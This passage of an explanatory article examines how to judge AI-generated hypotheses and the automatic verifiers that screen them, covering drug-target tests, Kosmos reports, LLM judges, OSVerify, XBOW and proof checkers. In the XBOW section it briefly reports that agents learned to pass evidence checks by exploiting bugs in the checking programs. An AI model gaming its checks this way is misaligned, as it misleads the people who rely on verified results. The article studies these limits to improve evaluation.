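| Share of comparable drugs that would pass | Enrichment factor for three hits in five | Chance that five random picks do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2 | 16% |
| 60% | 1 | 68% |

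The choice of comparison drugs also matters. Binimetinib, one of the three hits, is already approved to treat melanoma. Most drugs on a list of 2,300 have nothing to do with cancer, so a person could probably beat a random draw from that list just by picking cancer drugs. A random draw of cancer drugs would be harder to beat. A random draw from Co-Scientist's top 30 would instead test whether the oncologists improved on the system's list.

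### Control groups for hypotheses

In the liver study, Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of protein that help switch genes on and off. For comparison, co-author Gary Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two others. Guan and colleagues then tested drugs against each of the five on tiny liver-like clusters of human cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs against Peltz's two did not.

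This comparison is better than none, but it is very small. If all five targets had been equally promising, there would still have been a 30% chance that both successes were among Co-Scientist's three. The gap is wider when counting drugs instead of targets, with four of Co-Scientist's five succeeding and neither of Peltz's two, but three of the four successful drugs block the same protein. Peltz also seems to have chosen from the targets that Co-Scientist hadn't suggested, which may have ruled out the best ones.

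A convincing control group would have to be much larger. If the true success rate were 30% for an AI system's picks and 10% for random picks, researchers would need to test about 62 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the true rates were 60% and 5%, a dozen or so of each could be enough. The laboratory staff shouldn't know which picks came from the system, especially if they judge the results by eye.

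Such comparisons take much less work when a computer can look up the answers. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, had Claude and GPT models propose claims about how design and training choices for machine-learning models affect each other. Complete tables of results already existed, so a program could check every claim exactly. Yang and Shi registered their main analyses in advance.

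They wanted claims that were both true and hard to guess, so they used a panel of other language models to estimate how likely each claim was, as a baseline for guessing. Their measure, excess truth, is the share of claims that are true minus the panel's average estimate. If the panel gives each of ten claims a 90% chance and nine are true, the excess is zero. If it gives each a 30% chance and six are true, the excess is 30 percentage points.

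The best procedure was to draft a large pool of claims and then select some in a separate step. This did better than choosing at random from the same pools, so the selection step improved the results. But the claims concern tables of computer experiments, and a model that sorts them well may not be able to sort drug candidates.

### Ratings in place of tests

Developers who can't run many laboratory tests often rely on ratings. Co-Scientist gives its hypotheses Elo ratings, like those used in chess, based on which ones win its own debates. Across 203 research goals, these ratings kept rising as the system spent more time on a problem. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on any independent measure of truth.

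The human evaluation of Co-Scientist gives weaker support. Experts ranked its output and that of three other models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5. Random ranking would also give a given model an average of 2.36 or better more than a third of the time.

Robin also uses a language model to rank its hypotheses. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as random selection would give. This is a kind of enrichment factor, but it measures agreement with experts. Ghareeb and colleagues had also used the experts' comparisons to write the model's instructions. If the experts are wrong about which drugs will work, a model that closely reproduces their rankings will be wrong too.

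A rating can also fail to reflect whether the evidence makes sense. *HypoKG* (2026) tested models that turn chains of biomedical facts into hypotheses. When the facts in a chain were out of order, the average score for how well a hypothesis fitted its evidence fell from 2.81 to 2.01, but the novelty score hardly changed, from 2.79 to 2.78. Selecting hypotheses for novelty would therefore have kept many with scrambled evidence.

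Optimizing for ratings can make claims less accurate. When Yang and Shi tuned their procedure for higher scores from a language model judge, the scores rose, but the share of true claims fell sharply for every model that generated claims.

Human ratings have a similar weakness. Si and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of AI-written and human-written research ideas before and after researchers carried them out, and the AI ideas' ratings fell more. Some decline is normal, because ideas chosen for high ratings include some that the raters had overrated. The human ideas control for this, so their smaller decline suggests that AI ideas in particular look better on paper than in practice. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey, *AI for Auto-Research*, that generated ideas often get worse when people implement them.

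### Checking Kosmos statement by statement

Many hypotheses concern existing data, so checking them doesn't require a new experiment. Kosmos, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kosmos*, takes a data set and a research objective, works for up to 12 hours, and writes three or four reports. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports by redoing the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had used. They found 79.4% accurate. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

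| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

The 57.9% rests on only 19 statements, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. But if interpretations were as reliable as the other statements, they would score this much worse by chance only about 2% of the time. The difference matters because the interpretation is usually the discovery. A report with nine correct sentences about the data and a wrong conclusion in the tenth would still score 90%.

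Mitchener and colleagues chose the three reports as representative. A random sample would have ruled out a flattering choice. They also present seven discoveries. Three reproduce findings that people had already made, which makes them useful as a test but not new. Of the other four, two add support to existing discoveries, one is a new method of analysis, and one is a new finding about how neurons age.

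The paper highlights these seven runs but gives no success rate for Kosmos as a whole. A single run could also produce lucky hits, since it includes 166 data analyses on average. If each analysis tested one false hypothesis at the 5% level, about eight would come out positive by chance, and a system that wrote its reports around the most striking results could easily include some of them.

*When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside evaluation, tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells respond to radiation. To check for this sort of luck, it compared the genes Kosmos had singled out with random control sets of the same number of genes from the same data. If 300 of 1,000 random sets fit the data as well as the chosen set, the fit is not good evidence that Kosmos chose the right genes, even if the result is significant on an ordinary statistical test.

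One hypothesis had good support, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate. The comparison may also have been too lenient, because genes often work in groups and a random set isn't a perfect match for a set of related genes. It also reused the data Kosmos had analysed, so it couldn't show whether the findings would hold in a new experiment.

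### Hypotheses that are only partly true

A drug can pass a test without confirming the hypothesis behind it. KIRA6, the one success among Co-Scientist's three new leukaemia candidates, slowed growth in all four leukaemia cell lines tested. A useful treatment must also spare healthy cells, so Gottweis and colleagues also tested it on a non-cancerous line. The table gives the concentration that halved growth, so lower numbers mean a stronger effect.

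| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| Non-cancerous cells | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the non-cancerous cells. But the dose needed to halve growth in two of the leukaemia lines was five to ten times higher than in the non-cancerous cells. KIRA6 slowed the growth of all four leukaemia lines, but the claim that it harms leukaemia cells much more than other cells held only for KG-1a.

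A drug can do well in a test on cells and still do little for patients. Binimetinib strongly slowed the growth of three of the four leukaemia cell lines, but an earlier trial had found that it did little by itself for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients. It may work better for them, but the cell experiment couldn't distinguish between the two uses.

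Robin's result raises similar doubts. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and its first hit was a drug called Y-27632. A published paper had already reported that the drug has this effect on such cells, and Robin had found that paper in its literature search. The new part was the suggestion to use this type of drug for dry macular degeneration. When people called the idea obvious in retrospect, Andrew White, one of Robin's creators, replied, "Everyone can debate how obvious it was," according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. He argued that what matters is whether it eventually helps patients.

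Ripasudil, the second hit, is the same type of drug as the first, Y-27632, so its success isn't independent. Ghareeb and colleagues report that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but they tested it at five times the concentration. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the uptake of particles 7.5-fold, while a person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses suggest that the drug has an effect, but the smaller figure makes it look much less promising.

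The test was also less specific than the one Robin had suggested, which would have measured whether the cells took up fragments of light-sensing cells, the waste they clear in the eye. The team used fluorescent beads because they were easier to get. A drug that makes cells swallow more of anything would pass this test, whether or not it could slow the disease. FutureHouse has since reported confirming the effect in human retinal cells, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to the original cell line but still doesn't test whether the drug treats the disease.

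A more specific prediction is harder to get right by luck. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread among many species of bacteria. The question had taken years of experiments to answer, and they had not yet published the answer. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis, that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts, matched the laboratory's finding.

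Few rival explanations would have passed that test, so the match is better evidence of skill than slower cell growth is. However, the match was on a single question, and the researchers who asked it knew it had an answer. An ordinary search also includes questions for which the available evidence points to nothing useful.

Judging novelty is harder still. The Co-Scientist preprint describes its liver targets as "three novel epigenetic modifiers", but the version that *Nature* published in 2026, also titled *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, leaves out the word "novel". In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems, most of them built for computational research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems but had reported a method for checking whether results were new for only 38%.

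Materials scientists had a similar argument a few years earlier. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted large numbers of new crystals, and the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making dozens of compounds. In 2024, other researchers questioned how many of the crystals were new and whether the A-Lab had identified its products correctly. Laboratories often identify a powder by how it scatters X-rays. A new compound can produce almost the same pattern as a known one that contains the same elements in a less regular arrangement, so software looking for the new compound may report it when the sample contains only the known one.

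Ding and colleagues conclude that success in such a laboratory depends on reliably identifying what it makes. A robot can mix and heat the right ingredients every time, but if the X-ray analysis can't tell the new compound from the old one, the analysis has a likelihood ratio close to 1. More such experiments would then increase the number of reported discoveries without making any of them more credible.

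### Testing one hypothesis several times

Researchers can make a loose test stricter by adding more tests, but only if they count the failures. If they accept a hypothesis at its first success, however many experiments that takes, a false one is more likely to pass.

Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a system called POPPER to avoid this error. It uses language-model agents to test a hypothesis in sequence while limiting the chance of accepting a false one. The mathematics of such a limit can be quite simple. Suppose a true hypothesis would pass each experiment 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and the researcher wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a false hypothesis. The researcher

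1. starts with a score of 1;
2. multiplies it by 3 after each success, because a success is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true (60% against 20%);
3. multiplies it by 0.5 after each failure, because a failure is half as likely if the hypothesis is true (40% against 80%);
4. accepts the hypothesis if the score reaches 10.

Two successes in a row give a score of 9, which isn't quite enough, and three give 27. Three successes and one failure give 13.5. A true hypothesis needs about seven experiments on average.

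If the hypothesis is false, each experiment multiplies the score by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 on average, so the expected score stays at 1 however many experiments the researcher runs. Because the score can't be negative, its chance of reaching 10 is at most one in ten; otherwise the average would be above 1. This limit holds even if the researcher decides after each experiment whether to continue based on the score, but it would not hold if the researcher ignored the failures.

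The guarantee applies to one hypothesis at a time. A large search in which few hypotheses are true needs a stricter limit or a method that controls the false discovery rate across all the hypotheses tested.

The calculation also assumes that each experiment provides new evidence, so multiplying the ratios from ten analyses of one data set could greatly overstate the evidence.

A high score also doesn't rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same results. In one run, Kosmos examined why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. It found raised levels of certain molecules and concluded that the cells were recycling old material instead of making new molecules. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data included only the amount of each substance at one moment, which isn't enough to determine which process was responsible. An experiment that tracked the molecules over time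 could distinguish between the two.

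## Experiments with automatic checking of candidates

Laboratory tests and expert reviews are the slowest part of most searches, so developers have begun to automate the checking too. Some use ordinary programs, and others use additional language models. Either can let a search run much longer, but how far to trust a candidate that passes depends on the checker's error rates.

### The ceiling on precision

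In the earlier example of System F, the verifier accepted some wrong answers as well as right ones, so more attempts didn't make an accepted answer any more likely to be right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that accepting wrong answers limits what repeated attempts can achieve, however much computing they use.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single problem. If the verifier accepts each attempt, right or wrong, with probability s, and a user makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that the submitted answer is right is

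precision × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The term in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 100% as N grows. The precision comes from the earlier formula, with the success rate per attempt as the base rate. Precision doesn't depend on N, so it sets an upper limit on the result. The table shows the result for a system that is right in 10% of its attempts and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

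| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 66.7% |

If the verifier accepted only 2.5% of wrong answers, the ceiling would rise to 80%, and at about 0.5% it would reach 95%. If the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, the ceiling would be 100%, and false rejections would only increase the number of attempts needed.

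Over a set of problems, precision falls as attempts increase. Suppose a system solves 80 easy problems in 90% of attempts and 20 hard ones in 1% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the user stops at the first accepted answer to each problem, up to three attempts per problem yield about 80 right answers and three wrong ones. Continuing until the verifier has accepted an answer to every problem adds about three right answers and 14 wrong ones, for a total of 83 right and 17 wrong.

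Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed the original tests, then used a larger set of tests to find out which ones were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free.

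A weak model's accepted programs were also wrong more often than a strong model's. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would have done worse than GPT-4o with a single attempt. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would probably remove much of it.

### Language models as judges

Iyengar tested the limit on a wider range of verifiers. With more attempts, the chance that a Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer to a MATH problem rose to 98%, but the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

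Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, but theirs concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every right program. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. Since the verifier's error rates depend on the generator, anyone who switches to a better generator should measure them again.

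Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but it can do harm when most of them accept the same wrong answer. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a selection of the MATH problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking a majority vote of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the likelihood ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, this raised the share of submitted answers that were right by 4.8 percentage points.

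Those experiments used old models, but newer ones also have trouble judging proofs. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses research-level mathematics, human experts confirmed only 67% to 83% of the proofs that a model had accepted. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) attributes this weakness mainly to models failing to reject flawed proofs. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 55.8% on flawed proofs when its explanation of the error also had to agree with the experts'. Models did much better when only the verdict counted, because they sometimes rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

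A verifier's mistakes can also spread if developers train the next model on the candidates it accepted. In *NOVA*'s simple model of this loop, undiscovered candidates become exponentially rarer if training keeps favouring accepted ones. If each round halves their odds relative to an accepted candidate, ten rounds reduce those odds about a thousandfold. A wrongly accepted candidate gets the same advantage, so the system produces it more and more often. Keeping each new model close to the original limits the drift, but the false candidates remain in the collection.

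### Proposing errors, then judging them

Nie and colleagues tried to improve the verifier itself. They reasoned that it is easier to check whether a specific alleged error is real than to find an error in a long proof, so their system, OSVerify, separates the two jobs:

1. A model divides the solution into two parts and divides each of those again. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part.
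2. A validator, which can be the same model, examines each proposed error 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or fatal.
3. The solution's score is the largest share of "fatal" verdicts that any one error received.
4. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold, which the user sets to keep the false rejection rate low.

The experiments used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. In the voting method, the model judged each whole solution 16 times.

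| Test set | Invalid and valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Training the validator on examples of real and imaginary errors helped most on Putnam100, and the training data included other Putnam problems. The gain on research problems was only about four percentage points.

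The extra work OSVerify does per solution doesn't explain its lead over voting. When both methods processed about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per Putnam100 solution, OSVerify rejected 86% of the invalid ones and voting rejected 41%. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't improve voting.

A more serious concern is that Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions on which they measured the results. They therefore repeated the Putnam test with thresholds based on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting could keep rejections of valid solutions within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. This is good evidence that the method works on competition problems, but they didn't run the same check on research problems. With only 35 valid solutions to research problems, the 5% limit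 lets OSVerify reject just one, and one rejection in 35 is compatible with an actual rate as high as 15%.

Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that five of the 42 solutions originally labelled valid were invalid. With so few valid solutions, a handful of wrong labels can noticeably shift the threshold.

The time saved also depends on how rare valid solutions are. More than a third of the solutions in FirstProof-Eval were valid. If only 1% were, the review formula gives 100 reviews per hit with no filter, 68 with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained validator. Even with the trained validator, an expert would still spend nearly all of the review time on invalid proofs.

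Nie and colleagues then switched OSVerify to leading commercial models and ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. OSVerify also found a mistake in a number theory paper on the Manin constant that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed.

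These cases show that OSVerify can find errors that matter to specialists, but Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised on the preprints. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived correction, so a filter that rejected the preprints for their flawed proofs would have discarded 11 true results.

### Evidence that ordinary code can check

Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* describes how the security company XBOW checks vulnerabilities without relying on a model's opinion. An AI agent must supply evidence of a vulnerability, and an ordinary program then checks that evidence.

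In its simplest check, XBOW hides a long random string where an attacker should not be able to read it. If the agent can produce the string, it must have got past the software's protections. A standard random identifier has about 5 × 10^36 possible values, so an agent has practically no chance of guessing it. XBOW could therefore let its agents attack each program 100 times for each type of flaw without anyone reading the failures. It had reported 174 vulnerabilities by the time of the talk and had about 650 more waiting. Dolan-Gavitt found that the hardest part to automate was tracking down maintainers and sending them reports.

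A hidden string can only show that someone has read something private. Access-control flaws, such as one customer being able to open another's records, are harder to confirm automatically. So are flaws in business logic, where an application allows something its owner never intended. To recognize these flaws, the checking program would need the rules for who may do what. People can extend the method by placing strings in an application's private parts, though this takes manual work for each application. XBOW found an access-control flaw in Redmine, a project management program, this way.

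The title's "zero false positives" is also too strong. Some home storage applications deliberately let users read any file, so an agent can retrieve the string without having found a flaw. Where XBOW couldn't plant a string, it relied on other evidence, and agents learned to satisfy some of those checks by exploiting mistakes in the checking programs. Dolan-Gavitt describes three such cases. Stricter checks reduce false positives but miss more real flaws.

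### Agents assigned to disprove a finding

A second agent can examine flaws that ordinary code can't confirm. Joseph Thacker and a collaborator called JD spent five months building a system to search for vulnerabilities, according to the security training company PentesterLab (2026), which summarizes their post "The Bug Bounty Singularity: Our Hackbot". About 80% of the system's raw findings were false. They then added an agent whose only job was to disprove findings, which cut the share of false ones to about 60%.

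Precision therefore doubled, from 20% to 40%, and the number of findings to read per hit fell from 5 to 2.5. The second agent has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. It must have rejected about 63% of the false findings if it kept every true one, and more if it threw out some true ones. PentesterLab doesn't report how many true findings were lost.

Thacker and JD reported 126 vulnerabilities. The companies had accepted or were still assessing 77, 35 were duplicates, and 14 didn't count as vulnerabilities. Only 11% of the reports were wrong, far below 60%, so some further check, probably by people, must have removed most of the remaining false findings before submission. The method also doesn't filter out all duplicates, since an agent can fail to disprove a finding that somebody else has already reported.

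Much of the value came from access-control flaws, which are hard for XBOW's programs to confirm. The two methods therefore suit different flaws, but they can be combined. In another case PentesterLab describes, automatic tests crashed the compression library zlib. The crash was real, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber judged that it depended on a situation unlikely to occur in practice. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also uses agents that try to disprove each finding.

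Companies that receive vulnerability reports have started to use agents too. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that sorts these reports for about $2 each. Elastic, a software company, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. The system was calibrated against 3,300 real reports and agreed with human decisions 85% of the time.

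Agreement, like accuracy, can be high even for a useless filter. At curl, where 15% to 16% of reports describe real vulnerabilities, a filter that rejected every report would also agree with the maintainers about 85% of the time.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Proof checkers come closest to removing the limit on precision, but only for the formal statement they receive. Someone first has to translate the problem into formal language, and small details can change its meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so the rule (a − b) + b = a fails when a = 2 and b = 3. A careless translation of a true conjecture could therefore have a trivial but valid disproof. A translation can also include assumptions that nothing satisfies, which make any conclusion provable.

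A few bad translations can account for most of the hits, because faulty statements are often easier to settle. If a system attempts 100 translated conjectures, ten of which contain a mistake that makes them trivial, it might settle all ten and three of the other 90. Lean would correctly accept all 13 proofs, but only three (23%) would settle the intended conjecture. Most of Aletheia's correct answers similarly addressed a misread version of the question.

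*Magenta* (2026) calls this problem the "autoformalisation gap" and adds a language model that compares each formal statement with the original. The design assumes that comparing two statements is easier than writing the formal one. If the model caught eight of the ten faulty translations in the example and passed all the sound ones, three of the five remaining proofs (60%) would settle the intended conjecture. The precision of the whole process would again depend on a fallible model, even though Lean checked the proofs correctly.

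Rejections can be misleading too. *Magenta* points out that Lean may reject a proof because the mathematics is wrong or because the system made a mistake in writing a sound argument as code. If the system can't tell which has happened, it may abandon an argument that only needed its code repaired, or keep repairing the code when the argument needs new mathematics.

Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new or worth knowing. Searching its library for a match would help little, because the library covers only a small part of published mathematics.

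### Judging which findings matter

Epoch AI has tested whether models can make some of these judgements in its own research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch graded the models' work by the standards it applies to its employees. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

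*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

This evidence comes from one organization's tasks, and judging a research report differs from judging a proof or a vulnerability. Still, both weaknesses matter for a system that selects its own best candidates. If a model overrates all its own work by the same amount, it will accept too many candidates but still rank them correctly, and a stricter threshold can correct for that. Iyengar found something similar with 19 scoring models. Most of them passed more wrong answers from a stronger generator than from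 a weaker one, but the difference disappeared when each generator had its own threshold. A stricter threshold doesn't help if a model can't recognize its most important findings, because the ranking is wrong.
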